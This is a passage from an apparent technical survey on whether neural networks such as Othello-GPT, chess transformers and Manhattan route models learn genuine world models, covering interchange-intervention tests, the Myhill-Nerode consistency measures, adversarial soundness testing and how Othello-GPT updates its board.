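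A swap then mixes numbers from the codes of two different runs. Ordinary runs do not produce these mixtures, so φ⁻¹ can be defined freely on them. Each mixture implies values for the algorithm's variables, and those values determine the algorithm's output. φ⁻¹ maps the mixture to an activation vector that makes the network give that output. The third assumption guarantees at least one such vector. A small enough change to the vector does not alter the top output, so there are uncountably many. Each mixture can therefore have its own vector, which keeps the map invertible.

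The inverse map therefore contains a table of the algorithm's answers, much as the inverse map in the circuit contained the comparison. If a network solved Othello perfectly, an algorithm with no board would pass every interchange test, and so would the rule engine. The algorithm could store the raw list of moves and compute what to play in a single final step. So when the maps are unrestricted, passing every interchange test is no evidence that the network represents a board.

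### What happens when experimenters train such maps

The theorem guarantees that a map exists but not that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity. The simplest left the neurons as they were, the next applied a linear rotation or reflection, and the most complex were invertible neural networks with up to ten layers.

The first task was the two-pair puzzle, with each object a list of four numbers. A small three-layer network solved it more than 99% of the time. With linear maps, the score for the algorithm that compares both pairs fell substantially in the third layer, which seemed to show where in the network the variables were accessible. With non-linear maps, the scores were nearly perfect in every layer. On networks with random weights, the most complex map still scored over 80%.

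The exception was an algorithm that copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step. It scored about 50% with every kind of map, roughly what guessing gives on a yes-or-no task. Sutter and colleagues think their invertible networks were too small to find the map guaranteed by the theorem. Geiger and colleagues take this result as a sign of how complex and contrived such maps have to be.

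The second task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Each input introduces two people, for example Juana and Kristi, and ends with one giving something to the other. The model has to name the recipient. The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task.

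With a non-linear map, the algorithm matched models of every size, including the two that had failed to learn the task. Accuracy reached 100% on untrained models, which means that a model unable to output the recipient's name when run normally still gave the algorithm's answer after every test swap. The two smallest models scored lower when trained than when untrained.

Sutter and colleagues repeated the test on the largest model at different stages of training. The model began to solve the task at around step 3,000. A map with eight layers scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training, when the weights were random. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only later in training. The linear map came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and the map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance.

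The results on untrained models fall outside the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. But they are more worrying for practical research, because the misleading maps came from ordinary training rather than a table of infinite size.

### The same worry in philosophy

Philosophers raised a version of this problem much earlier. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that, on a simple account of computation, almost any physical system runs almost any program. For example, a program might pass through the states P, Q and P. A stone warming in the sun also passes through three physical states. If we label the first and third of these P and the second Q, the stone goes through the program's states in the right order, but only because we chose the labels to fit.

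David Chalmers replied that a computation is more than a sequence of states, because each state is made up of separate components. A physical system that implements the computation must have a separate part for each component, and those parts must affect one another as the program's rules specify. The rules also cover what would have happened if a part had been in a different state. The stone fails because labeling its actual history does not give it separate parts that affect one another in the right way.

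Interchange interventions impose these same requirements, since they need a separate location for each variable and test what happens when one variable takes a value it did not have. Geiger and colleagues regard the 2025 theorem as a stronger triviality argument than the older ones because it applies even when the match has to hold under interventions. The theorem is narrower in one respect, because it concerns networks that already give the right outputs, while Putnam and Searle had in mind systems that do nothing like the task.

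### Restricting the map to linear functions

The most common remedy is to allow only linear maps, which rules out the trick in the circuit. Another reason for the restriction is that later parts of a network can easily use information that a linear function can read. In the Pythia experiment, the linear map was the only one whose score roughly followed what the model had learned.

The restriction assumes that networks store their variables linearly, and some do not. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one symbol at a time. These networks learned to repeat a sequence by storing each symbol as a direction and its position as a magnitude. If the same symbol appears twice, both copies lie along the same line, so no linear map can separate their positions. Geiger and colleagues add that nobody has yet found a variable in a pretrained large language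 model that is both non-linear and shown by intervention to affect the output. A variable that looks non-linear may also turn out to be linear, as Othello-GPT's board did when researchers described the discs as "mine" and "yours".

Even linear maps can match a network to an algorithm it does not use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a thought experiment in which a copy of a language model has an extra neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no connections to anything later, so the copy behaves exactly like the original. The false hypothesis that the verb is singular after "man" and plural after "woman" will nevertheless pass a test that uses a direction halfway between the new neuron and the direction that controls the verb's number. Swapping activations along this halfway direction turns a difference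 in gender into a change of number.

This resembles the edits through dormant pathways described in the section on editing, but here the direction that changes the output can be one the model uses in ordinary sentences. The paper proves that such an invertible linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs by the feature, another steers the output, and the gaps between the groups are large enough compared with the spread within them. A similar result holds for pure rotations under stricter conditions.

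The paper's other example is more plausible than the hypothesis about gender and number, which is too absurd to mislead anyone. To add 27 and 64, people add the ones digits, get 11, and carry 1 to the tens. Adding 18 and 11 involves no carry. If a model has a carry variable, copying its value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81.

Llama 3.1, a language model with eight billion parameters, gets over 99% of such sums right. Pure rotations did not reliably produce the expected change. A rotation followed by a linear map of two coordinates did much better, and would count as finding the carry on the usual criterion. Sutter and colleagues (2026) then checked how the model responded across the plane of those two coordinates. The ordinary sums separated by carry along one diagonal, but the model's answer rose or fell by 10 along the other. For agreement in number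 between subject and verb, which the researchers consider a genuine feature, a single direction could both separate the ordinary inputs and change the model's answer.

They also removed the two coordinates from the activations. Accuracy on the sums fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing two random directions. This is strong evidence that the model hardly needs these coordinates to add, but not proof, since other parts of the network may have compensated. The result also doesn't show whether the model has a carry variable elsewhere.

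### Charging for the map's complexity

Another option is to allow non-linear maps but penalize their complexity. Sutter and colleagues (2025) point out that this revives the debate about how much a probe learns by itself. They mention one study that applied control tasks to interchange interventions.

In the Pythia results, the more the model had learned, the simpler the map needed for a perfect score, so a penalty on the map's complexity could measure how much a model has learned. A high score from a linear map on the trained model is therefore some evidence of a correspondence, but the eight-layer map's score is weak evidence because that map did as well on random weights. The two-layer probes on Othello-GPT passed a similar comparison with random weights.

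There is no agreed way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. If a linear map scores 85% and a small non-linear map scores 99%, the extra accuracy may come from information the network stores non-linearly or from computation the map adds, and nobody has a general way to tell which. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They recommend deciding case by case, and suggest linear maps when there is reason to believe the network stores the relevant features linearly. They thought their own results on Pythia hinted at linear storage but could not turn that intuition into an argument.

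### Requiring the map to work on new inputs

The map in the theorem covers every possible input, but a map that has learned arbitrary codes from a sample is like a lookup table and should fail on inputs that differ from the sample. Sutter and colleagues (2025) tested this in the task with Juana and Kristi by training the map on one set of names and testing it on another. Accuracy on the new names was low.

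The new inputs have to differ in kind from those used to fit the map. In the main experiments, the maps worked on new sentences even for untrained models, so an ordinary split into training and test data did not show that anything was wrong with them. Editing Othello-GPT on unreachable boards was a harder test, because the probes used for the edits were trained only on boards that occur in real games.

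Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's conclusion and rest their whole answer to it on generalisation. In their view, a network implements an algorithm whenever some suitable translation makes the algorithm a constructive abstraction of the network, and they allow any translation to count. By this standard, the circuit with D₁ and D₂ implements the algorithm with B₁ and B₂.

The best argument for this position starts from the widely held view that explaining something causally means identifying what makes a difference to it, so that we could control it and say what would happen if things were different. A translation that passes every interchange test meets this standard for the inputs it covers, since we can use it to set one variable while leaving the others as they were, and to predict the result correctly every time. If we cared only about a fixed list of inputs to one fixed network,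 it is hard to see what further fact could make the algorithm the "real" one.

But we almost always care about more than that. We observe a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to predict the rest, and to know how it will change with further training. The task is usually open-ended too. Suppose a child solves the puzzle with shapes and faces, and we say that she compares each pair and then compares the results. We would expect her to succeed with arrows too, as long as she can tell up from down. If she fails, we conclude that our explanation was wrong or too broad, even if it fitted everything she had done before.

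On this account, the sense that some matches are fake is a judgement about explanation. The contrived map for the circuit gives perfect control over known cases but no basis for predicting new ones. A map that uses the system's own way of storing information is more likely to carry over to new cases. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and others in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how a model would behave on variants of a task. In one task, the model had to judge whether a price fell between two limits, and the variants could change the currency.

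They also compare the theorem to older results, welcomed by researchers, which prove that any agent with a certain kind of success must contain a corresponding internal structure. None of those results limits how complicated the mapping to that structure may be. On this reading, the theorem describes precisely the sense in which a network implements every algorithm for its task, and the interesting question is which of these algorithms help us predict something.

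Their account also explains why an imperfect match can be better. Othello-GPT occasionally ranks an illegal move first, so strictly speaking it implements the rules of Othello plus a list of exceptions. The rules alone are simpler and probably a better guide to new games. They also let us call the exceptions errors. Geiger and colleagues list three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property: it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and it can get the property wrong. Probes test the first condition, and edits test the second. The third makes sense only if we sometimes prefer a simple description to an exact one.

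This account persuasively explains why people reject contrived matches, but it does not give experimenters a procedure. On this account, a good map should use the network's own way of storing information, and the right restriction may depend on the kind of system and task. Someone still has to choose which new inputs count as a fair test. Testing is easier in games because a rule engine can supply the correct answer for any position, including positions chosen to be unlike those used to find the map.

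### Several explanations for one network

Choosing a simple map does not guarantee a single answer. Maxime Méloux and three colleagues asked in 2025 whether this kind of research can identify a unique explanation. Sutter and colleagues (2025) summarise the results of that study as showing that several different algorithms can match the same network, and that a single algorithm can match different parts of it. *Parasite Features* treats non-uniqueness as separate from the problem it studies, because a unique match could still be spurious. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that the alignment maps between two given models are not unique.

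Some of this variety is harmless. In the puzzle, we could replace "the first pair matches" with "the first pair differs", do the same for the second pair, and get an algorithm that passes the same tests. It describes the same computation in different words. An algorithm that combines two steps of another into one is also compatible with it.

Two descriptions of the circuit with D₁ and D₂ are in real conflict. In the first, the circuit compares each pair and then compares the results, while in the second it works out the answer in one step and copies it. Each description passes every swap under its own map, but they differ on whether the comparison of the first pair affects the answer. Changing D₁ alone doesn't change the output. This fits the second description directly, but fits the first only if we reinterpret the change as one that alters B₁ and B₂ together.

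In Othello, the rule that converts "mine" and "yours" into colours has the same form as the map from D₁ and D₂ to B₂. If any invertible map is acceptable, the interchange tests cannot distinguish a model of the board in terms of "mine" and "yours" from one in terms of black and white, so choosing between them requires a preference for linear maps.

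## Testing behaviour for consistency with the domain's rules

Some tests use only a network's predictions, so an experimenter can run them without knowing where or how the network represents the board. If the network tracks the board, its predictions after different lists of moves should agree or differ as the rules determine. Probes, edits and interchange interventions all require access to the network's activations, and their results depend on the choice of probe or alignment map.

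### Legal moves without a board

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a simplified version of Connect-4 to show that a high rate of legal moves can mean little. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until every column is full, whether or not anyone gets four in a row. A move is illegal only if its column is full. If each column has room for 1,000 discs, a model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 makes a legal prediction in more than 99% of states, even though it contains no information about the board.

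Vafa and colleagues (2024) prove that a model can produce exactly the games that the rules allow if, after every possible history, it gives some probability to every legal move and none to any illegal one. The usual test doesn't show that a network meets this condition, because it checks only the top-ranked move and because networks score close to 100% without reaching it. A nearly perfect score means much less than a perfect one, since the Connect-4 model gets a nearly perfect score without any information about the state.

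### What the Myhill-Nerode theorem implies

We may have to look several moves ahead to tell two Connect-4 positions apart by their legal moves. Suppose each column holds six discs. One game begins with four discs in column 1, and another begins with one disc in each of columns 1 to 4. Any two further moves are legal in both games, but three more discs in column 1 are legal only in the second, because the first has room for only two more there.

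The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about formal languages, guarantees that such a continuation exists. It covers any domain with finitely many states in which a state and a move together determine the next state. Call two histories equivalent if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. According to the theorem, the smallest model of the domain has one state for each class of equivalent histories. Two requirements follow:

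- Histories that reach the same state must allow the same continuations, as the first section noted for Othello.
- For histories that reach different states, at least one continuation must be legal after one history and illegal after the other. Otherwise we could merge the two states without changing which games are legal, and the model would not have been the smallest.

The second requirement applies only to the smallest model. For example, two full Othello boards can have different colour patterns, but neither allows any further moves. They are therefore the same state in terms of legal moves, and no test of continuations can show whether a network distinguishes them.

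### Two move orders that reach one board

In Othello, Black can open at E3, White can reply at F3, and Black can continue at F4. Black can also play F4 first and E3 third. In either order, Black's first move turns the white disc on E4 black, White's reply turns it white again, and Black's second move turns it black once more. Both games reach this board, with White to move:

| | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
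| D | | black | white |
| E | black | black | black |
| F | white | black | |

White has two legal moves, D3 and F5. A network that tracks the board should allow both moves, whichever of the two move orders led to the position, and should also allow the same continuations after either order. If it allows D3 after only one of the orders, it is treating the same position as two different positions.

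Comparing this board with the one after E3, D3, C4 tests the second requirement. On the second board, White can play B3, B5, F3 or F5. F5 is legal on both boards, so accepting it doesn't show whether the network distinguishes them. D3 is legal only on the first board and B3 only on the second, so a network that distinguishes the boards should accept each move only after the history that makes it legal.

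### From the theorem to two measures

For two states s₁ and s₂, Vafa and colleagues (2024) define the boundary as the set of shortest continuations that are legal from s₁ but not from s₂. In each of these continuations, every move before the last is legal from both states. The network's boundary is the set of shortest continuations that it accepts after a history u₁ but not after a history u₂. Because a network gives every move at least a tiny probability, acceptance requires a threshold. In the main experiments, the network accepts a continuation if it gives each of the continuation's moves a probability above 1%.

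With u₁ leading to s₁ and u₂ leading to s₂, the two boundaries give two scores:

- recall = the share of the true boundary that the network accepts after u₁ and rejects after u₂
- precision = the share of the network's boundary that is legal from s₁ and illegal from s₂

The different-state test, which the paper calls sequence distinction, reports both scores for pairs of different states. The same-state test, or sequence compression, uses two histories that reach the same state. The true boundary is then empty, so precision is 1 if the network accepts the same continuations after both histories and 0 otherwise. Since continuations can be many moves long, both tests also provide evidence about the updating condition from the first section.

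A network's full boundary is too large to compute, so Vafa and colleagues take two histories that lead to the same state, sample 30 continuations from the network after the first, and check whether it also accepts them after the second. The pair fails if the network rejects any of them. More samples could only reveal more failures, so the reported same-state scores are upper bounds.

The Connect-4 model that always assigns each column a probability of 1/7 shows why both tests are necessary. It accepts every continuation after every history, so it scores perfectly on the same-state test but has zero recall on the different-state test.

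### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues (2024) applied these measures to transformers trained on routes through Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained one transformer on shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides, another on shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third on random walks. Each training sequence names a start and a destination, then lists a compass direction for each street taken. The state is the current intersection and the destination.

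| Training routes | Top direction legal | Probe finds intersection | Same-state precision | Different-state precision | Different-state recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The figures of 100% are rounded, and no network was perfect. The first network also found the true shortest route for 97% of pairs of endpoints that were not in its training data. Even the best network failed the same-state test for half the states, although all three seem to have learned the map by the older standards. The best network's same-state score was 100% when Vafa and colleagues compared only the next direction instead of longer continuations, so a test of just the next step would not have revealed the problem.

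The scores depend on the threshold. With a threshold of one in a million, the random-walk network's same-state precision rises to 0.99, but its different-state recall falls to 0.11. With a threshold of 10%, recall is perfect, but same-state precision is 0.16. None of the thresholds tested gives high scores on both tests, so the conclusion does not depend on choosing 1%.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by 6,400 of the random-walk network's routes. Some of its streets ran in impossible directions, and others would have needed flyovers to cross the streets below. They then took correct routes and changed directions at random, at the same rate as the network's errors. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to Manhattan. Occasional random errors therefore don't fully explain the flaws in the network's map.

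The errors matter when the driver has to leave the planned route. In one experiment, a random legal direction sometimes replaced the network's choice, and the network had to continue from there. When 1% of directions were replaced, the network trained on shortest routes produced valid routes 69% of the time, down from 99% with no replacements. When 10% were replaced, the rate was 8%. The network trained on random walks still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half its directions were replaced, which suggests that varied training data can make a network robust even without a fully consistent map.

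The same paper reports a similar gap in language models that were current in 2024. GPT-4 solved every three-person seating puzzle whose clues determined the answer. But when two lists of clues allowed the same seating arrangements, it treated them consistently only 21% of the time.

### The two copies of Othello-GPT

The copies of Othello-GPT trained on synthetic and on championship games differ much more on these tests than on legal moves:

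| Network | Same-state precision | Different-state precision | Different-state recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The synthetic copy nearly meets both requirements. This result doesn't rely on a decoder, so it independently supports the probe and edit results on the same network. To find pairs of histories, Vafa and colleagues simulated 1,000 random games and looked for boards that occurred in at least two games. Random games soon diverge, so the same-state result applies mainly to openings.

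The championship copy's same-state score of zero is harder to interpret. Expert players avoid bad moves, so a network that imitates them may give a legal but bad move a probability close to 1%. A slight change in that probability between two histories would then count as a failure. The order of the moves may also carry information about who is playing, as the chess network's sensitivity to players' skill suggests. Treating two histories differently could therefore improve predictions of human games, even when both histories reach the same board.

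These explanations do not account for the results with forced moves. When a random legal move replaced the network's choice 1% of the time, the championship copy completed only 66% of games without an illegal move, and at 10% it completed 5%. The synthetic copy completed 99% and 97% at those rates. Because this test uses no threshold and does not penalise strategic preferences, it is strong evidence that the championship copy does not reliably follow the rules away from expert play. As with the legal-move rates, though, the comparison cannot show whether the cause is strategy or lack of data.

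### What a network carries over to new tasks

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test how a network generalises when it learns something new. If it has learned to model games in terms of board positions, a little further training should lead it to rules that depend on the board. The paper calls this tendency an inductive bias.

For Othello, the experimenters gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network on 100 examples. They then recorded its predictions on other move lists, and repeated this with 100 sets of labels. Two measures summarise the predictions:

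- respecting state = how often two histories with the same board get the same prediction
- distinguishing state = how often two histories with different boards get different predictions

Both scores are rescaled so that 0 corresponds to guessing and 1 is perfect. All the test histories came from reorderings of the same set of moves, so that a network could not score well just by recognising which squares appear in the list.

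After pretraining on 20 million games, the transformer's top-ranked move was legal 99.9% of the time. It scored 0.703 on respecting state and 0.624 on distinguishing state. A transformer trained on the same labels without pretraining scored 0.708 and 0.843. In four other architectures, pretraining improved the score for respecting state and lowered the score for distinguishing state. By this test, pretraining on games gave the networks no clear tendency to generalise by board state.

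Vafa and colleagues (2025) suggest that the networks group boards by their legal moves instead. Two different boards can have the same legal moves, and the transformer distinguished such pairs less often (0.458) than pairs with different legal moves (0.625). The other architectures showed the same pattern. The researchers also trained a network to output the whole board. Even when it got some squares wrong, the legal moves on its predicted board often matched those on the true board.

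The distinguishing measure may exaggerate the problem. A network that represents the board square by square has similar activations for boards that differ in one disc, so it will tend to give them the same label. This tendency lowers its score when the labels are random, even though it is a natural result of representing the board. This explanation is an inference from the design of the test, but the paper's transfer results are consistent with it. Pretraining helped a great deal on questions whose answers vary more smoothly with the board. It raised the transformer's accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6% at judging which colour had more discs, and from 85.5% to 96.5% at judging whether Black had more discs in the top or bottom half. The pretrained network therefore contains information about the board that later training can use.

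In the paper's most widely discussed experiment, a transformer trained on 10 million simulated solar systems predicted orbits almost perfectly. When the researchers trained it further to predict gravitational forces, its predictions were poor. They searched for a formula that fitted those predictions and got a different meaningless law for each of five samples. A comparison model given the true positions, velocities and masses recovered Newton's law each time.

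In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace much of this failure to how the network was trained. The 2025 experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own vector, so the vectors did not initially encode which positions were close together. Even after training, a linear map from these vectors recovered the coordinates only roughly (R² of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect fit). Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs. The resulting transformer fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler did. When they also restricted its attention to the most recent positions, it developed representations of Newtonian force. Their data set was simpler, with one planet orbiting a fixed sun, and they examined the network's internals instead of repeating the 2025 test. Still, the result shows that a transformer's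 failure to learn a particular domain model may depend on data and design choices that an experimenter can change.

### An opponent that provokes illegal moves

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid the probability threshold by testing a single property. Let legal(u) be the set of legal moves after history u, and m(u) the move that the network plays. The network is sound if

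m(u) ∈ legal(u)

for every legal history u after which at least one legal move exists. One counterexample is enough to show that a network is unsound. Soundness doesn't require a network to know all the legal moves, and Balogh and Jelasity justify this limit by theory. No method can be guaranteed to learn exactly which sequences are legal from examples alone, even in simple domains, but under reasonable assumptions it is possible to learn to produce only legal ones.

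Random games are an inefficient way to look for counterexamples, so Balogh and Jelasity have the network play chess as Black against an opponent that searches for its weaknesses. The opponent may play only legal moves. For each legal move a, it looks up the probabilities that the network would give to illegal replies b, and plays the move for which the largest of them is highest:

a* = argmax over legal a of [ max over illegal b of p(b | u, a) ]

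The network then plays its top-ranked reply. If the reply is illegal, the opponent has succeeded, and otherwise the game continues.

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 networks with the same 12-layer architecture. Three of their six data sets contained random games (500,000, two million and ten million). The others contained 500,000 high-quality games, eight million games by the chess program Stockfish, and 16 million human games from Lichess. For each data set, they trained one network to predict the next move as usual and one to predict the whole distribution of legal moves. They also trained a second version of each network jointly with a linear board probe. Each network played 1,000 games against each opponent, starting from ten-move openings taken from its training data.

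On ordinary test games, the 12 networks trained on the three largest data sets made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. The searching opponent nevertheless defeated the four networks trained on ten million random games in 97% to 99% of games. None of the 24 networks was sound. For the standard network trained on ten million random games, the results were:

| How the opponent chooses among legal moves | Games in which the network failed |
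|---|---|
| Searches for likely illegal replies | 97.2% |
| Plays at random | 67.3% |
| Tries to make the board probe wrong | 54.1% |
| Plays the move the network finds least likely | 51.6% |
| Plays the move the network finds most likely | 17.2% |

This network made legal moves 99.86% of the time on test games. If its errors were independent and equally likely in every position, it would make at least one illegal move in about 10% of games with 75 replies. It did so in a much larger share of games against the searching opponent, so its errors cluster in certain positions that are legally reachable but rare in ordinary games.

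The failure rates include cases where a network wrongly declares the game over, as well as illegal moves. For the networks trained on ten million random games, these false endings accounted for between a third and a half of the searching opponent's successes. A false ending also violates the rules, but it may reflect a specific weakness in recognising checkmate and stalemate rather than a general failure to track the board.

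Many networks, especially those trained to predict all legal moves, also broke down abruptly when games passed 150 moves, the limit in the training data. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the networks have no abstract board representation independent of the game's length. But this architecture learns a separate vector for each position in the sequence, and training never adjusted the vectors beyond the limit, which could explain the breakdown more simply. Networks with a newer architecture, LLaMA, could sometimes play legal moves past 150 but were even less sound overall, so the main finding does not depend on this defect.

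### Familiar and unfamiliar openings

The standard network trained on Lichess games looked much sounder than its counterparts trained on random games when opponents started from familiar openings. To test whether a better grasp of the rules explained this, Balogh and Jelasity started its games with random legal moves that were not in the training data.

| Opening | Failures against the searching opponent | Failures against random play |
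|---|---|---|
| 10 familiar moves | 38–39% | 10.7% |
| 20 unfamiliar moves | 66.7% | 24.4% |
| 40 unfamiliar moves | 78.5% | 36.0% |
| 60 unfamiliar moves | 86.4% | 49.5% |

One suggested explanation is that training on human games leads the network to concentrate its probability on a few sensible moves, which tend to keep play within familiar territory. Its low failure rate in familiar openings would then be partly because it rarely reaches positions where it goes wrong. The copy of Othello-GPT trained on championship games also did well until forced moves took it away from expert play.

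The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the unfamiliar openings were longer than the familiar one, so the network was tested on later positions. Testing familiar openings of 20, 40 and 60 moves would show how much of the increase comes from length alone. But the steep rise makes it doubtful that the network learned rules that apply equally well to all positions.

### Do the decoded boards affect the moves?

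Balogh and Jelasity also conclude from their probes that, in most of the networks, the decoded board plays no causal role in predicting the next move. This seems to contradict Karvonen's finding that removing a piece from a chess network's represented board changed its moves to match. The disagreement matters because both studies used linear probes and large collections of Lichess games.

Two results suggest that the network does not choose its moves from the board that the probe decodes. An opponent that played to confuse the probe did make it less accurate, but the network failed less often against this opponent than against random play. If the network relied on the decoded board, errors in that board should have led to more illegal moves. Training the network and the probe together also made almost no difference to soundness, even though the jointly trained probes on the larger data sets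 were close to 100% accurate.

A second test compares two gradients. Let x be the vector that the last layer produces, g_B the direction in which the probe's error rises fastest as x changes, and g_N the same direction for the error in the next-move prediction. The cosine distance between them is

1 − (g_B · g_N) / (|g_B| |g_N|)

It is 0 if the gradients point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular. The averages for the 24 networks ranged from 0.966 to 1.000. A small change to x that improves the decoded board therefore has almost no effect on the prediction. Randomly chosen directions in a 768-dimensional space are also nearly perpendicular, so this result does not require any special separation between the decoded board and the prediction.

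The third piece of evidence comes from the illegal moves that the probe-confusing opponent provoked. If the network had been following a wrong board, its moves should have been legal on that board. On the three largest data sets, this was true of only 2% to 19% of them. In the remaining cases the move was illegal on the decoded board too, so the probe was right about whatever ruled the move out and the network played it anyway. (The paper's text describes this ratio the other way round from the table's caption, but only the caption's reading supports the argument.)

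These results show that the board decoded by these probes does not determine the networks' moves. They are weaker evidence that the networks don't use a board, because all the probes read the last layer. Only the final classifier comes after that layer, so the vector there must hold scores for the next move, and any calculation from the board to the moves has already happened. In Hazineh and colleagues' Othello networks, the last two layers still held a decodable board, but only edits to earlier layers changed the moves. We would expect perpendicular gradients in the last layer if a network used the board earlier and then left a copy in the residual stream. This objection is an inference from the Othello experiments, not a published result about these chess networks.

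The labels may also be a problem, because the probes classified pieces as black or white, whereas Karvonen's used "mine" and "yours". Some of the probes trained on frozen networks were still accurate, but in Othello the relative labels matched the directions the network used. Joint training rewards the network for putting a readable board in the last layer, whether or not it needs one to predict the next move. The near-perfect accuracy of the jointly trained probes may therefore be weak evidence of how a network trained only on moves works.

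A fairer test would train probes with relative labels on the middle layers of the same 24 networks, then repeat the attack and the gradient comparison there. Editing those layers could show whether the networks' moves follow the board represented in them, including in positions where the networks fail. For now, Karvonen's successful edits are compatible with the last-layer results, because they concern different networks and different stages of the computation.

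The kinds of illegal move also suggest that tracking the board is only part of the difficulty. Moving from an empty square, or moving an opponent's piece, clearly indicates that the network has represented the board incorrectly. But among the most common errors were moves of the player's own pieces that were not legally able to move, for example because the player had to answer a check. Others broke rules about castling, promotion or jumping over pieces. The searching opponent provoked such errors more often than the other opponents did. Balogh and Jelasity caution that these errors can come from an incorrect board representation as well as from a poor grasp of the rules. However, a network could represent every piece correctly and still make these errors if it judges legality with many local rules that do not cover every position.

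## Recovering the rules from the network's components

Every test so far starts from rules that people already know, because a rule engine supplies the correct answers. Li's work on Othello-GPT in 2022 and 2023 left open whether someone could recover the rules from the trained network without assuming them. A method that did this for Othello might also work in a domain whose rules nobody has written down.

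The game's rules determine how a move changes the board and which moves are legal on a given board. A network could compute either one with a single compact procedure for the whole board or with many local rules that each cover a few squares. *Actually Othello-GPT has a linear emergent world*, an early essay, argues that a domain model implies a modular design, in which many early circuits (groups of components that carry out one step) would together compute the board and many late circuits would each use it.

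### How the network updates the board

The easiest part of the board to track is which squares are empty, because a square is occupied once its name has appeared in the list of moves. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* traces this computation to the start of the network. The vector for a move already records that its square has just been filled. Each layer has eight attention heads, which copy information between positions in the list, and some of those in the first layer copy this record to later moves. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe could distinguish empty squares from occupied ones 76.8% of the time before the first layer's attention and 98.9% of the time immediately after.

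Colours are harder because they depend on flips. Nanda and colleagues trained a probe to detect which discs the latest move had flipped. Its F1 score, which is high only when false alarms and misses are both rare, rose from 75% at the earliest point tested to 97% in the later layers. The edit described earlier, which subtracts this "flipped" direction for one disc, showed that the network uses the signal.

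Cao and colleagues compared pairs of legal moves from the same position. One move flipped exactly one disc, and the other could not have reached that disc along any line. Over 1,000 such pairs, the gap between the probe's logits for the two colours on that disc differed by an average of 14 between the two moves, which changes the odds by a factor of about a million. The decoded board therefore follows the flipping rule closely in ordinary positions, but the comparison does not show how the network computes the flips.

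An Othello rule engine computes board states one move at a time. It takes the previous board, adds the new disc, flips the trapped ones, and repeats this up to 60 times. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need about as many layers as there are moves to follow this procedure, and Othello-GPT has eight. When a layer processes the latest move, it can use only what earlier layers computed at the previous moves. The finished board for the previous move comes out of later layers, so it isn't available as a starting point.

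In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar (2025) proposes that attention supplies a substitute. Most heads attend either to the current player's earlier moves or to the opponent's. Their attention to each earlier move hardly changes from game to game and is usually weaker for moves further back. Together, the heads compute something like a weighted average of a disc's colour over recent moves, with extra weight on moves that flipped it. In one example, the network's early representation had the wrong colour for D3 at the previous move. The next attention layer corrected the colour by drawing on an earlier move that had flipped D3.

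To test this account, Maar kept only the residual stream's average and its component along the probes' directions, and passed these through the attention layers. The colours decoded afterwards agreed with those from the unmodified layers 81.8% of the time, and up to 97% for some combinations of layer, move and square. Maar calls the account a rough approximation.

Attention can bring forward an old colour, but something still has to apply the latest flips. Jennifer Lin and three colleagues argued in 2024 that Othello-GPT relies on many local rules for this, which they called a bag of heuristics. Singh and colleagues give one of their examples, neuron 421 in the second layer:

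- if A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, then mark B4, C4 and D4 as "yours"

"Yours" is the right label for discs the last player captured, because it is now the opponent's turn. The rule is often right, since a move at the edge of the board with two discs below it often captures in that direction. But it depends only on whether B4 and C4 are occupied, not on their colours. Suppose Black plays A4 when B4 and D4 are white and C4 is black. Only B4 flips, but the neuron's rule would also turn D4 black. The probes read the board almost perfectly in later layers, so other components must correct most such errors.

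In the second experiment, Maar looked for exact flipping rules instead. Each candidate rule specified a disc at the end of a line, a direction, and the number of discs a move should flip before reaching that disc. Maar matched neurons to these rules by comparing their average activity when the rule applied and when it did not. For each move, Maar then kept the neurons in a layer that matched the rules that applied, and set the rest to their averages. If the kept neurons performed the flips, the layer should still have flipped the right discs. But the layer did no better than when Maar set all its neurons to their averages, except in later layers, where Maar had kept many neurons.

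Maar expected the experiment to succeed, because the weights of individual neurons seemed to fit such rules and one worked example had passed the test. The result is mild evidence against the claim that single neurons carry out readable rules, though Maar notes the matching criterion may have been too loose and the code may contain a bug. The test also covered only rules that specify the colours in the line. Neuron 421 follows no such rule, so the experiment is stronger evidence against exact flipping rules than against approximate ones whose errors cancel each other out.

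### How the network gets from the board to the legal moves

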